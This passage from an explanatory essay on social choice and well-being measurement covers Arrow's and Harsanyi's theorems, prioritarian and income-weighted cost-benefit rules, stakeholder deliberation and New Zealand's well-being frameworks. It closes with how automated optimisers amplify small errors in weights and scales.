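The council could instead ask residents to grade each project "good", "acceptable" or "poor", then rank the projects by their median grades. With an odd number of residents, this method satisfies all five conditions once they are restated for grades, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. However, it works only if residents mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards could differ widely, their grades contain no more usable information than their rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies. Life satisfaction scores raise the same problem.

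### Which premise falls when people can be compared

Arrow's framework also assumes, separately from its five conditions, that a rule can use only people's rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Such a rule can't account for one person having far more at stake than another.

Amartya Sen extended the framework in 1970 by replacing each person's ranking with numbers for their well-being. He found that Arrow's result still holds if the numbers show how strongly each person prefers one option to another but can't be compared between people. Suppose choosing the centre over the clinic adds 2 points to a tenant's well-being and takes 3 from a nurse's. If nobody can compare their points, multiplying all of the tenant's numbers by ten describes her life equally well, but her gain is then 20 and the nurse's loss is still 3. A rule that has to give the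 same answer for both descriptions can't use the sizes of the gain and the loss.

Some rules satisfy all five conditions once the evaluator can make interpersonal comparisons, so the evaluator can keep the conditions and drop the ban on comparing people. The comparisons don't have to be very detailed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes three kinds, each sufficient on its own: who is better off than whom, who gains more than whom, and who is above or below some fixed line, such as a poverty line.

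By Arrow's theorem, an evaluator who refuses to compare one group's gains with another's losses because such comparisons seem too speculative has to accept cyclic rankings, a dictator, or one of the other failures Arrow lists. The theorem doesn't show that these comparisons are possible.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding people up

John Harsanyi, who proposed using extended preferences to compare people, also argued that an evaluator should add up their well-being. His aggregation theorem, which he published in 1955, is one of his main arguments for utilitarian ethics, according to d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. It has three premises:

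1. Each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory. This means that numbers U can represent them, and that the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The evaluator's ranking of gambles follows the same theory, with numbers V.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the evaluator. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

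Harsanyi proved that the evaluator's numbers must then be a weighted sum of everyone's, plus a constant:

V = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

A coin toss shows why. Let a tenant and a nurse each have a utility of 1 if they get what they want and 0 if they don't. In one gamble, heads satisfies only the tenant and tails only the nurse. In another, heads satisfies both and tails neither. Each person has an even chance in both gambles, so both are indifferent. By the third premise the evaluator is indifferent too, and by the second

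½V(1, 0) + ½V(0, 1) = ½V(1, 1) + ½V(0, 0)

This rearranges to

V(1, 0) − V(0, 0) = V(1, 1) − V(0, 1)

Satisfying the tenant therefore adds the same amount to V whether or not the nurse is satisfied. Similar gambles show that equal steps in one person's utility must add equal amounts to V. A weighted sum is the only kind of formula with both properties.

Pareto indifference alone allows some weights to be zero or negative. To make them all positive, the evaluator must also prefer any option that somebody prefers and nobody opposes.

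In the coin toss, one gamble always satisfies only one person, while "both or neither" always treats the two alike. An egalitarian might therefore prefer "both or neither", even though the tenant and the nurse don't mind which gamble they face. Harsanyi's third premise rules out that preference.

Sen and the economist John Weymark raise a different objection, which Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. They allow that Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of these utilities, but deny that he has connected the utilities to well-being. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, John Broome calls this "the standard objection".

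Suppose a cautious tenant's utility is the square root of her well-being. She values a coin toss between well-being levels of 0 and 100 at ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, the same as a guaranteed level of 25. If everyone is like her, adding up utilities means adding up the square roots of people's well-being. In that sum, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, so Harsanyi's formula would support a rule that utilitarians reject.

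Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" is a precise quantity, separate from the utilities, that they could fail to match. This is a good reply if the evaluator starts without a scale, but it is less useful to a council that already measures life satisfaction from 0 to 10, because residents' choices between gambles may not follow that scale. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, instead add assumptions to the theorem to give its conclusion a utilitarian meaning.

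Even if the utilities do measure well-being, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling all the nurse's utility numbers and halving her weight leaves every ranking unchanged, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone has chosen a common unit. The theorem also concerns one given set of preferences, so it doesn't require the weights to stay the same if those preferences change. Mongin (1994) proved a similar result for rules that have to cover many possible sets of preferences, but accepted that some questions of interpretation remained open. An impartial evaluator would presumably weight everyone equally once their utilities were on a common scale, but impartiality isn't one of Harsanyi's premises.

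### The total, the worse off or the worst off

Suppose the evaluator can place everybody on a common scale of well-being from 0 to 100. Three plans would leave a tenant, a carer and a nurse at these levels:

| | Tenant | Carer | Nurse | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 4 | 49 | 100 | 153 | 19 | 4 |
| Plan B | 16 | 49 | 81 | 146 | 20 | 16 |
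| Plan C | 25 | 36 | 49 | 110 | 18 | 25 |

The last three columns apply three different social welfare functions. With W for a person's well-being, they are

Utilitarian score = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ

Prioritarian score = g(W₁) + g(W₂) + … + g(Wₙ)

Worst-off score = the lowest of W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ

The function g always rises with well-being, but more and more slowly, so a gain of a given size counts for more the worse off the person is. The table uses the square root for g. Plan A ranks first under the utilitarian rule, Plan B under the prioritarian rule and Plan C under the worst-off rule.

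Moving from Plan B to Plan A lowers the tenant's score by 12 points and raises the nurse's by 19. A utilitarian approves because 19 is more than 12. A prioritarian who compares the square roots of the scores objects, because the tenant's square root falls by 2, from 4 to 2, and the nurse's rises by only 1.

The worst-off rule, also called maximin, adapts a principle that the philosopher John Rawls defended for resources and liberties rather than well-being. The rule rejects Plan B because the tenant would have 9 fewer points than under Plan C. The carer's 13 extra points and the nurse's 32 make no difference, and neither would gains to a million other people. This is hard to accept when the loss to the worst-off person is tiny. The rule also ignores gains to everyone else when the worst-off person's level stays the same. To fix this, Rawls broke ties by comparing the second-worst-off person's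 level, then the third's, and so on.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler favours the prioritarian rule. In *Well-Being and Equity*, he argues that each person has a separate moral claim to have their interests respected, and that claims count for more when the person is worse off. He also admits that this rule, like all rules based only on well-being, can't distinguish someone who had bad luck from someone who is badly off through their own irresponsibility.

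A prioritarian can choose any of the three plans, depending on how much priority they give the worse off. If g(W) is W raised to a power between 0 and 1, Plan A beats Plan B once the power is above about 0.8. If g(W) is −1/W, which favours the worse off much more strongly, Plan C comes first.

The prioritarian rule also needs a meaningful zero. If the analysts add 50 to every score in the table, the gaps between people stay the same, and so do the utilitarian and worst-off rankings. But the prioritarian winner changes, with Plan A now scoring 29.55 and Plan B 29.52. Life satisfaction scores have no obvious zero, because it is unclear which score is no better than death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1978 theorem by the economists Deschamps and Gevers about evaluators who can compare both levels and gains but have no fixed zero. Under Arrow's conditions and a few others,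 such as treating people alike, their rule must be either Rawls's rule with its tie-breaks or essentially utilitarian.

Prioritarians have more trouble with risk. Suppose two residents each have a well-being of 49, and the council offers them a coin toss that would leave one at 100 and the other at 4. The toss gives each an expected well-being of 52, so if both want the highest expected well-being, both prefer it. A prioritarian who adds the square roots of the resulting well-being levels gets 10 + 2 = 12 with the toss and 7 + 7 = 14 without it, and refuses because one of the two will certainly end up very badly off. Adler thinks prioritarianism is worth holding despite this conflict with unanimous preferences. A utilitarian can reply that both residents knew one of them would end up badly off and wanted the toss anyway.

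### Weighting pounds by income

Governments rarely have well-being scores for everyone, and mostly add up costs and benefits in pounds or dollars. Cost-benefit analysis normally counts a pound the same whoever receives it, so it can favour a project that takes from poor people to give slightly more to rich ones. A distributional weight is a multiplier that makes the same gain count for more when it goes to a poorer person or group.

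In the 2026 Green Book, the UK government lets analysts use the formula

Weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, because £30,000 goes further for one person than for a family of four. The power of 1.3 is an estimate, based on international evidence, of how quickly the benefit of an extra pound falls as income rises.

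Suppose the national median is £30,000. A group with a median of £20,000 gets a weight of 1.5^1.3, or about 1.69, and a group with a median of £45,000 gets about 0.59. A project that gives the poorer group £100 million and costs the richer group £150 million then has these totals:

Unweighted: £100m − £150m = −£50m

Weighted: 1.69 × £100m − 0.59 × £150m = about +£81m

Using the weights is optional, but analysts who use them must also present the unweighted figures. A minister who sees both totals can tell whether the project passes only because of who gains from it. If a project has redistribution as one of its aims, or has highly significant effects on different groups, analysts should also estimate how it changes each group's welfare.

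The government suggests testing a range of incomes, since a group's median is often uncertain. If the poorer group's median could be anywhere from £18,000 to £22,000, the weighted total runs from about £106 million down to £61 million. The total also depends on the power and is zero at 0.5, so anyone who opposes this project on distributional grounds has to believe that the value of an extra pound falls much more slowly as income rises than the Green Book assumes. The logarithmic income formula behind HM Treasury's upper price for a WELLBY corresponds to a power of 1, which would give a total of £50 million. The project passes at either power, but the two parts of the official guidance use different estimates of how much more a pound is worth to a poor household.

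These weights favour the poor, but they are utilitarian because they reflect how much more good a pound does for someone with less money. A prioritarian would add a further weight because the people who gain are worse off. Since the utilitarian weights adjust only for the value of money, analysts should apply the formula to changes in income and not to every benefit that has a price. WELLBYs have the same price for everyone, so weighting them by income would count one point of life satisfaction for a person in the poorer group as 1.69 points. Someone could defend that as extra priority for the worse off, but it can't be justified on the grounds that an extra pound does less good for richer people.

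The main practical objection is that taxes and benefits may be a better way to help poor people. If the government could move £100 million from the richer group to the poorer one at no extra cost, the weighted total would be about £110 million, compared with £81 million for the project. Adler mentions leaving redistribution to the tax system as a possible reason for other officials to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This is a good reason when the transfer will happen, but if an official rejects the project in favour of a transfer that parliament never makes, the poorer group gets nothing.

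American agencies could use similar weights for a little over a year. In November 2023, the White House Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, to let agencies weight costs and benefits by income with a power of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version, under which agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses. At a power of 1.4, the project above would be worth about £91 million, so the American and British estimates were close. The larger difference is whether officials may show decision makers a weighted total at all.

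### Counting groups or counting people

Income weights adjust for how rich a group is but not how large it is. In the clinic example, the three groups' weights on living conditions averaged 0.45, above the 0.4 at which the ordinary average starts to favour the clinic.

Now suppose the town has 7,000 tenants, 1,000 carers and 2,000 health workers. The average weight per person is

(7,000 × 0.3 + 1,000 × 0.35 + 2,000 × 0.7) / 10,000 = 0.385

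This favours the centre, by 0.562 to 0.554, although people's values and the projects are unchanged. With the geometric average, where the threshold is about 0.46, the centre wins under both ways of counting, so the council wouldn't need to choose between them.

If the groups count equally, each carer's opinion counts seven times as much as each tenant's, and each health worker's three and a half times as much. Harsanyi's theorem leaves such weights open, and here they come from the membership lists. They also depend on how the town divides people into groups. If doctors and nurses registered separately, both with a weight of 0.7, the mean of the four groups would be about 0.51 and the clinic would win on either average.

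Counting people avoids this, because splitting a group doesn't change how many people are in it. If the weights are combined by ordinary averaging, it also amounts to a utilitarian sum, because scoring a project with the residents' average weights gives the same result as scoring it with each resident's own weights and averaging the scores. That sum is meaningful only if a point on a tenant's score is worth the same as a point on a nurse's, which is again an interpersonal comparison.

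However, a large group can dominate a head count. If the residents voted on the clinic, the centre and the bus, there would be no cycle, because the 7,000 tenants would win every vote. The carers and health workers could change their minds about all three options without affecting the result.

A vote also leaves out how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose building the clinic instead of the centre would raise each health worker's well-being by 5 points and lower everyone else's by 1. The centre would win a vote by 8,000 to 2,000, but the clinic would produce more total well-being, because the health workers would gain 10,000 points and everyone else would lose 8,000. Giving small groups an equal voice is a crude way to protect people with a lot at stake, because it helps every small group, including those with little to lose. Estimating the gains and losses directly is better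 when the evidence is good enough.

### When groups disagree about the facts

So far we have assumed that the groups agree about what each project would do. In practice they often disagree about that too, and then even a unanimous vote can be misleading.

Suppose the council proposes a building that will become a clinic if enough people register with a doctor, and otherwise a community hall. Health workers want a clinic and tenants want a hall. Each person gains 1 point of well-being if their group gets its way and loses 2 if it doesn't. The health workers are 90 per cent sure that the building will become a clinic, and the tenants are 90 per cent sure that it will become a hall. By their own estimates, members of both groups expect to gain

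0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7

Both groups therefore support the building, but only because they disagree about what it will be used for. Whichever use it ends up with, members of one group will gain 1 point each and members of the other will lose 2.

An evaluator who rejects the building overrules a unanimous preference. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) reviews and extends a series of impossibility results for evaluators who want never to do this. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in the 1990s showed that if people disagree about probabilities, an evaluator who uses a single set of probabilities and always respects unanimity must follow one person's preferences alone.

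If health workers favour a gamble on the number of registrations that affects only them, and nobody else minds, the evaluator has to go along with it. Doing this for every such gamble means using the health workers' figure of 90 per cent. Gambles that affect only tenants require using the tenants' figure of 10 per cent. The evaluator can't use both figures, and so must give one group's well-being a weight of zero.

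In 2016, Danan and colleagues studied whether people who are less certain are easier to satisfy. They let each person have a range of probabilities. If the health workers put the chance of a clinic between 50 and 90 per cent, and the tenants put it between 10 and 60, the evaluator can use the overlap from 50 to 60 without ignoring either group. If the ranges don't overlap, the evaluator has to ignore someone.

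Nakamura considers people who find some probabilities more plausible than others without firmly ruling the rest out. Overlapping ranges are no longer enough in this case, and an evaluator who respects every unanimous preference must give somebody a weight of zero unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible. If the health workers think 55 per cent is the single most plausible figure and the tenants think 54 is, the evaluator has to ignore one group, even if their views are otherwise almost the same. The proof assumes that each person has some outcomes that matter to them alone. This is reasonable for residents with private interests, but less so for people who care about how their neighbours are doing.

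Ignoring a whole group because of one percentage point would be absurd, so it makes more sense to give up the rule that unanimity always wins. Residents have authority over what matters in their own lives, but that doesn't make them experts on how many people will register with a doctor. The evaluator can take values from the residents and probabilities from the best available evidence, and treat a unanimous vote as weak evidence when the voters' reasons contradict each other.

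The evaluator's own forecast may also be wrong. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, complains that policy analysts routinely make exact predictions from weak data, and would rather they reported the range that credible assumptions support. How much a range helps the council decide on its building depends on whether it counts groups or people equally. If the two groups count equally, the building brings a net loss whatever the chance of a clinic, so the council can reject it without a forecast. If people count equally, 7,000 tenants would lose 14,000 points from a clinic and 2,000 health workers would gain 2,000, while the tenants would gain 7,000 from a hall and the health workers would lose 4,000. The building is then worthwhile if the chance of a clinic is below 20 per cent, so a credible forecast of 10 to 30 per cent would leave the decision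 open.

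## Can stakeholders be brought to agree?

So far the evaluator has taken each group's weights as fixed and looked for a fair way to combine them. But people sometimes change their minds when they hear each other's reasons. If tenants, carers and health workers came to agree on the weights, the council would have much less combining to do.

"Consensus" can mean several things. The groups could agree on values, for instance by all giving living conditions a weight of 0.38. They could agree on a decision for different reasons, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, two people can both want to protect an endangered species, one because she thinks animals have rights and the other because he thinks the species might be useful. The groups could also agree on a procedure, such as a vote of all residents, and accept any result.

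To choose one building, the council only needs stakeholders to agree on the decision. Tenants might accept the shared building because it has room for community groups, and health workers because it includes a small clinic. That agreement won't help the council choose between a park and a school next year, because nobody has settled how much one good is worth relative to another. Agreement on values would carry over to the next decision, but it is the hardest kind to reach. Agreement on a procedure would also carry over, as long as the losers keep accepting it. Carers, for example, have little reason to accept a procedure based on a head count in a town where 7,000 of 10,000 residents are tenants.

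Amartya Sen would leave the weights to public discussion so that the people who have to live with them can examine and dispute them. He also thinks discussion helps people form their values. For example, a woman who never went to school may put little weight on education until she hears from neighbours who did.

Discussion could bring stakeholders to agree without producing a single set of weights. On the ordinary average, everyone in the town would favour the centre once all the weights were below 0.4. Tenants' and carers' weights already are, but health workers would have to lower theirs from 0.7, which is a large change to expect from a few public meetings.

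### Rating in rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get forecasts from experts. Organisers now also use it to decide what a measure should include:

1. They recruit a panel and draw up a list of items, often after asking the panellists for suggestions.
2. Each panellist rates every item in private, say from 1 (unimportant) to 9 (essential).
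3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the ratings and comments, without names.
4. The panellists rate the items again and can change their answers.
5. The organisers keep the items that meet a threshold set in advance, such as 70 per cent of the panel giving a 7 or higher. They stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the answers settle down.

Suppose 20 residents rate "a doctor within walking distance", and 12 of them give it at least a 7. That is 60 per cent, so the item does not pass. In the next round, three more residents raise their ratings to 7 or more after reading the comments, and the item passes with 75 per cent.

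It would also pass with 75 per cent if nobody changed their mind and four of the eight residents who gave it low ratings stopped answering. Organisers therefore need to report who dropped out. Even when everyone stays, the ratings don't show whether people found the comments convincing or just didn't want to be in the minority.

Anonymity makes it easier for a shy tenant to disagree with a confident doctor. But this kind of Delphi process produces a list of important items, not weights or trade-off rates.

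### Keeping each group's weights visible

The town's analysts have been using multi-criteria analysis, which scores options on several criteria and combines the scores using weights. Cathy Macharis, a transport researcher in Brussels, developed a version that keeps each stakeholder group's weights separate. Each group chooses its own criteria and weights, the analysts score every option on all the criteria, and each group gets its own ranking. Everyone then compares the rankings and discusses them.

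The groups in the town share two criteria and differ only in how they weight them. For each group, the table shows how far each project falls short of the group's favourite, using that group's weights and the ordinary average.

| Group | Clinic | Community centre | Shared building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenants | 0.050 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Carers | 0.025 | 0 | 0.023 |
| Health workers | 0 | 0.150 | 0.096 |

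The mean weight of 0.45 does not show the size of these gaps. Tenants and carers see a fairly small difference between the centre and the clinic, while health workers see a large one. The health workers could argue for the clinic on that basis, although this argument relies on an interpersonal comparison.

Stakeholders might also agree if the project were changed. Tenants object to the clinic because it scores only 0.40 on life satisfaction in the table. If opening its waiting room to community groups in the evenings raised that score to 0.48, all three stakeholder groups would rank the clinic above the centre, even though their weights had not changed.

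### Defining well-being together

Somebody has usually decided what well-being consists of before a group sets its weights. Alexandrova and Fabian, in *Democratising Measurement*, argue that the people affected should share in that decision too. They call well-being a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. To say that a child is doing well is to report something about her and to judge that it is good for her.

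Researchers can try to remove the value judgment from "well-being" by treating it as a technical term, or they can make the judgment themselves. Alexandrova and Fabian accept both approaches in some circumstances, such as highly theoretical work. They object when research is close to policy, because a definition can then change people's lives. They point to British researchers who identified mental illness as the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended more cognitive behavioural therapy. Such a recommendation can lead to coercion if officials make therapy a condition of unemployment benefits. People who could face that condition can reasonably claim a say in what the research measures.

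Alexandrova and Fabian instead propose coproduction, in which researchers, service providers and members of the public share power over how to define and measure well-being. Each group knows something the others don't. People who have been poor know how poverty affects a person's life, charity staff know which questions upset people asking for help, and academics know how to test a scale.

They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that gives emergency grants and helps people claim benefits. The charity wanted to know what "thriving" means for someone in financial hardship, and whether its work was helping people thrive.

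The project began with a survey in the charity's newsletter, which 1,550 users of its services answered. A working group then brought together equal numbers of people who had experienced financial insecurity, Turn2us employees and academics. Members interviewed each other across the three groups. After 23 interviews, the academics picked out common themes, and the whole group debated them until it agreed on a preliminary theory of thriving. The charity's board and 12 more people with experience of hardship commented on the theory, and a second newsletter survey asked users to endorse it.

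The group had good reasons not to use existing measures. Long questionnaires about people's capabilities were too demanding for someone desperate for money, and the charity had found that answers to questions about subjective well-being barely reflected the effects of its help. When Alexandrova and Fabian wrote about the project, the group had a definition and some possible survey questions but no validated scale. They present the project as evidence that coproduction is possible, which seems right, but it doesn't show that the same people could have agreed on how much debt relief makes up for a year of loneliness.

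### Two frameworks in New Zealand

The New Zealand Treasury began developing its Living Standards Framework in 2011 to remind its analysts that well-being involves more than income. The current version covers individual and collective well-being, institutions and national wealth. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *The Treasury's approach to reporting New Zealand's well-being*, the Treasury draws mainly on economic concepts.

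Another framework, He Ara Waiora, came out of a tax review. In early 2018, the Tax Working Group (2019) asked the public how tikanga Māori (Māori values and customary practices) could support a future tax system. It discussed an outline of the framework at a hui, or gathering, and tested a draft with Māori academics and practitioners that August. The Treasury later adopted the framework alongside its own.

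He Ara Waiora has three "ends": spirit, the natural world and the human domain, as translated by XRB, New Zealand's accounting standards board. It also has "means", such as making decisions by the right values and showing proper care and respect for others. Spirit is at the centre, and the well-being of the natural world comes before human well-being and makes it possible.

These differences go beyond how to weight the same list of goods. In a weighted average, enough extra income can make up for a polluted river. If people can live well only when the river is healthy, that trade-off makes no sense, and a healthy river is more like a minimum requirement. How officials reach a decision also matters, so a good result imposed on people could still count as a failure. The New Zealand Treasury acknowledged in a seminar description that applying the framework deeply would be hard for government,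 because the framework inverts many Western assumptions about well-being.

The Treasury kept both frameworks instead of trying to merge them. According to the OECD's *New Zealand's Living Standards Framework and He Ara Waiora Framework*, agencies had to use the Living Standards Framework when assessing value for money from the 2019 budget onwards, and He Ara Waiora gradually entered these assessments from 2021. For the 2019 budget, analysts used indicators to find 12 possible priorities, and ministers cut these to five after consulting experts. Keeping both frameworks avoided forcing Māori ideas into a list designed by economists, but ministers still had to decide what to do when the frameworks conflicted.

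New Zealand's *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020* required governments to explain how well-being objectives had guided their budgets. It also required the Treasury to report on the country's well-being at least every four years, based on indicators it selects using its own "best professional judgements". The Treasury drew on both frameworks for the first report, in 2022. According to Inside Government, a New Zealand news site, the Auditor-General later suggested basing future reports on conversations with the public, community groups, and Māori tribes and families.

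Under a new government, the New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* repealed both duties from 1 July 2026. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, said in the National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026) that a strong economy and better public services advance the country's well-being. The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, supported the repeal, partly because it wanted the Treasury to focus on its core competencies. The campaign group WEAll Aotearoa called the repeal a significant step backward in its *Public Finance Act Submission*.

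The 2020 Act did not name either framework, so repealing its duties doesn't abolish the frameworks, and Treasury analysts can still use both. But the government no longer has to show what difference the frameworks make, and the Treasury's leaders have committed to raising economic growth and lowering public debt, according to the Public Service Commission's *Performance Improvement Review of the Treasury* (2026). The people who developed He Ara Waiora agreed on a good deal among themselves, but their agreement did not bind later governments.

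### What discussion changes

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tests whether discussion brings people's preferences closer to being "single-peaked", even if it doesn't make them agree. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be put in one order, the same for everyone, so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, coal, gas and wind power can be ordered from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. If preferences are single-peaked in that order, someone who likes coal best will prefer gas to wind, and someone who likes wind best will prefer gas to coal.

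If everyone's preferences fit the same order, majority votes can't go in circles, and with an odd number of voters the median voter's favourite beats every other option. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which is about rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings. In the town's circular vote over the clinic, the centre and the bus, only two of the three groups fit any one order. With three options, at least two thirds of voters will always fit some order, provided nobody ranks two options equally.

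List and colleagues used nine Deliberative Polls covering 13 issues. In each poll, researchers interviewed a random sample of people and invited them to spend a weekend discussing the issues. The participants read balanced briefings, talked in small groups with trained moderators and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. At the end, they answered the interview questions again.

On average, the share of people who fitted the best single order rose by 10 percentage points. It rose about 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas utilities should supply electricity, and 12 points on moderately familiar ones. It didn't rise on three issues that people had already argued about a lot, such as the British monarchy. If the town has been fighting over the clinic for months, another weekend of discussion may not increase the share of residents who fit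 a single order.

Discussion did not generally bring people closer to sharing a favourite. Agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. In one Texas poll, discussion changed many people's minds and left them more divided. Among those with a clear favourite, 69 per cent initially chose new wind or solar plants. After the weekend, only 29 per cent did, while 51 per cent chose energy conservation.

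Part of the increase in orderliness seems to come from people making up their minds. Under List and colleagues' definition, a person needs a single favourite to fit any order. In that Texas poll, 149 of the 232 participants had one before the weekend and 224 had one afterwards. Among those with a favourite, the share who fitted the best order fell from 63 to 58 per cent. But people settling on a favourite doesn't explain the largest increase, which came when people in New Haven, Connecticut, discussed whether neighbouring towns should share property tax revenue. There, the share who fitted the best order rose from 57 to 82 per cent among people with a favourite.

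The New Haven poll also provides the best evidence that discussion caused the change. The organisers randomly assigned half the participants to discuss tax sharing first and half to discuss the local airport first. In each half, preferences about tax sharing became more orderly mostly or entirely around the time people discussed it, so reading at home doesn't explain the change. Across the polls that tested knowledge, the increase was 15 points for people who knew more at the end and 5 points for the rest. This suggests that learning contributed, although knowledgeable people may differ in other ways.

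More recent evidence on agreement itself is more encouraging. In 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin, who developed Deliberative Polling, and his colleagues brought together more than 500 registered American voters to discuss five national issues, including immigration and health care, over a long weekend. Compared with a control group who answered the same questions without attending, Democrats and Republicans who attended moved closer on policy and disliked each other less. In *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical*, Fishkin (2025) cites such evidence to argue that deliberation can reduce polarisation.

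The two findings are compatible, because the average Democrat and the average Republican can move closer while people within each party spread out. In the town, health workers could likewise come down from 0.7 and tenants come up from 0.3 while people within each group still disagreed a lot.

### Who speaks, what gets dropped and who is missing

Confident people tend to dominate meetings, so a consensus may mostly reflect their views. Rodriguez Takeuchi, in *Weighing people's values in evaluation*, warns that power dynamics make it especially hard to get weights from group discussions. The Turn2us working group had rules against domineering behaviour, and the project paid participants the equivalent of the London living wage. Both probably helped, but someone who may need another grant still has a reason not to contradict the charity's staff, even in a polite meeting. Anonymous ratings are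 safer for that person, but they don't allow a proper conversation.

A group can also reach agreement by leaving out whatever people disagree about. Suppose a fifth of a Delphi panel use wheelchairs and rate step-free access at 9, while everyone else rates it at 5. The item misses the 70 per cent threshold, and the final list looks like a consensus because the most contested item has been dropped. Alexandrova and Fabian describe something similar in health research, where researchers may drop a question because it has the wrong statistical properties, even though patients consider the ability it covers crucial to their quality of life. Organisers can publish the rejected items and who supported them. An evaluator can also keep a contested item and test a range of weights for it, starting from zero. Rodriguez Takeuchi likewise suggests aiming for a plausible range of values, since a single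 set may often be unattainable.

People who don't take part are harder to deal with. Newsletter readers may differ from the charity's other clients, and a few Māori experts can't speak for all Māori. Alexandrova and Fabian concede that coproduction may not suit national statistics, which affect a far larger and more diverse population.

Random sampling makes the participants more typical of the public, but discussion can then change their views so that they become less typical. In the Australian poll that List and colleagues studied, the share of participants whose first choice was a republic with a president appointed by parliament rose from 21 to 64 per cent. About 55 per cent of voters rejected that proposal in the 1999 referendum. Supporters of deliberation can argue that the poll showed what better-informed voters would have thought. Even if they are right, the council would have to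 govern residents who had not spent a weekend on the question, and those residents may feel that a decision was imposed on them even if they would have accepted it after discussion.

### Exaggerated weights and the median

All these methods assume that people report their values honestly. Suppose the council gives up on agreement and averages the groups' reported weights. The honest weights have a mean of 0.45, so the clinic wins on the ordinary average. If the tenants report 0 instead of 0.3, the mean falls to 0.35 and the centre wins, as it would if they reported any weight below 0.15. Showing everyone all the groups' weights makes it easy for the tenants to work out what weight to report.

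| Reported by tenants, carers, health workers | Mean | Winner by mean | Median | Winner by median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30, 0.35, 0.70 (honest) | 0.45 | Clinic | 0.35 | Centre |
| 0, 0.35, 0.70 | 0.35 | Centre | 0.35 | Centre |
| 0, 0.35, 1 | 0.45 | Clinic | 0.35 | Centre |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | Centre | 0 | Centre |

The health workers can respond by reporting 1, which brings the clinic back, and the carers can then report 0. Once every group reports either 0 or 1, the mean is the share of groups that want the clinic. The council is then in effect holding a vote in which the clinic needs 40 per cent of the groups, although nobody chose that rule.

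The median stays at 0.35 when the tenants exaggerate, because their weight is already below it and lowering it further doesn't change which weight is in the middle. They could move the median only by reporting more than 0.35, which would push it towards the clinic. The same holds in reverse for the health workers, and the carers already have the weight they want. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that honesty is always a best strategy under a median rule when preferences are single-peaked, which here means that each group prefers a final weight closer to its own.

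The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far the other weights are from the middle. The health workers could report 0.36 or 1 and the result would be the same, even if their patients urgently needed the clinic and the tenants hardly cared. The mean does reflect strong views, so people can gain by exaggerating theirs.

Stakeholders can also dispute who counts as a group, and the answer can change the median. If doctors and nurses register separately, the median rises to 0.525, midway between 0.35 and 0.7, and the clinic wins. If the council takes the median across people instead of groups, the median resident is one of the 7,000 tenants, so the weight is 0.3 whatever the other 3,000 residents report.

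With a third good, the median weights may no longer add up to 1. Suppose each of three groups puts a weight of 0.6 on a different good and 0.2 on each of the other two. The median weight on every good is 0.2, so the three medians add up to only 0.6. The council could scale them up to a third each, but a group's report about one good can then affect the final weights on the others, so a group may again gain by exaggerating.

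## What changes when a computer system must optimise one objective for many groups?

The town's councillors could overrule their index. If it ranked a building that everybody disliked first, they would look for a mistake in the weights or scales and choose something else. A computer system that acts on a score has no such check unless someone builds one in. It searches for whatever raises the score, so an error in the formula affects every decision until somebody finds it.

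The search also magnifies small errors in the weights. Suppose a housing association uses software to divide £1 million a year between damp repairs and social events, maximising an ordinary weighted average of living conditions and life satisfaction. Every £100,000 of repairs raises living conditions by 0.010, and every £100,000 of events raises life satisfaction by 0.012. The software spends everything on events if living conditions have a weight of 0.54, but everything on repairs if the weight is 0.55. Hardly anyone knows their weights that precisely, and a person who saw how close the two options were would probably have split the money.

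### Equal weights without equal influence

Errors of scale are harder to spot than errors in the weights. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a test program that compares a computer planner with two simulated markets in invented economies. The program scores each by a weighted sum of eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand for essentials, inequality between groups, rights violations and environmental burden. In the ten main runs, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the better market. The planner also scored best under all 25 randomly drawn sets of weights.

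Fernández Salguero objects that the scales are arbitrary. A loss that varies between 0 and 1 dominates one that varies over a narrow interval, even if their weights are equal on average. Suppose the available plans leave anywhere from none to all of the demand for essentials unmet, while their environmental burden ranges only from 0.40 to 0.45. If each loss has a weight of 0.5, going from the best plan to the worst on essentials adds 0.5 to the total loss, while going from the best to the worst on the environment adds 0.025, a twentieth as much.

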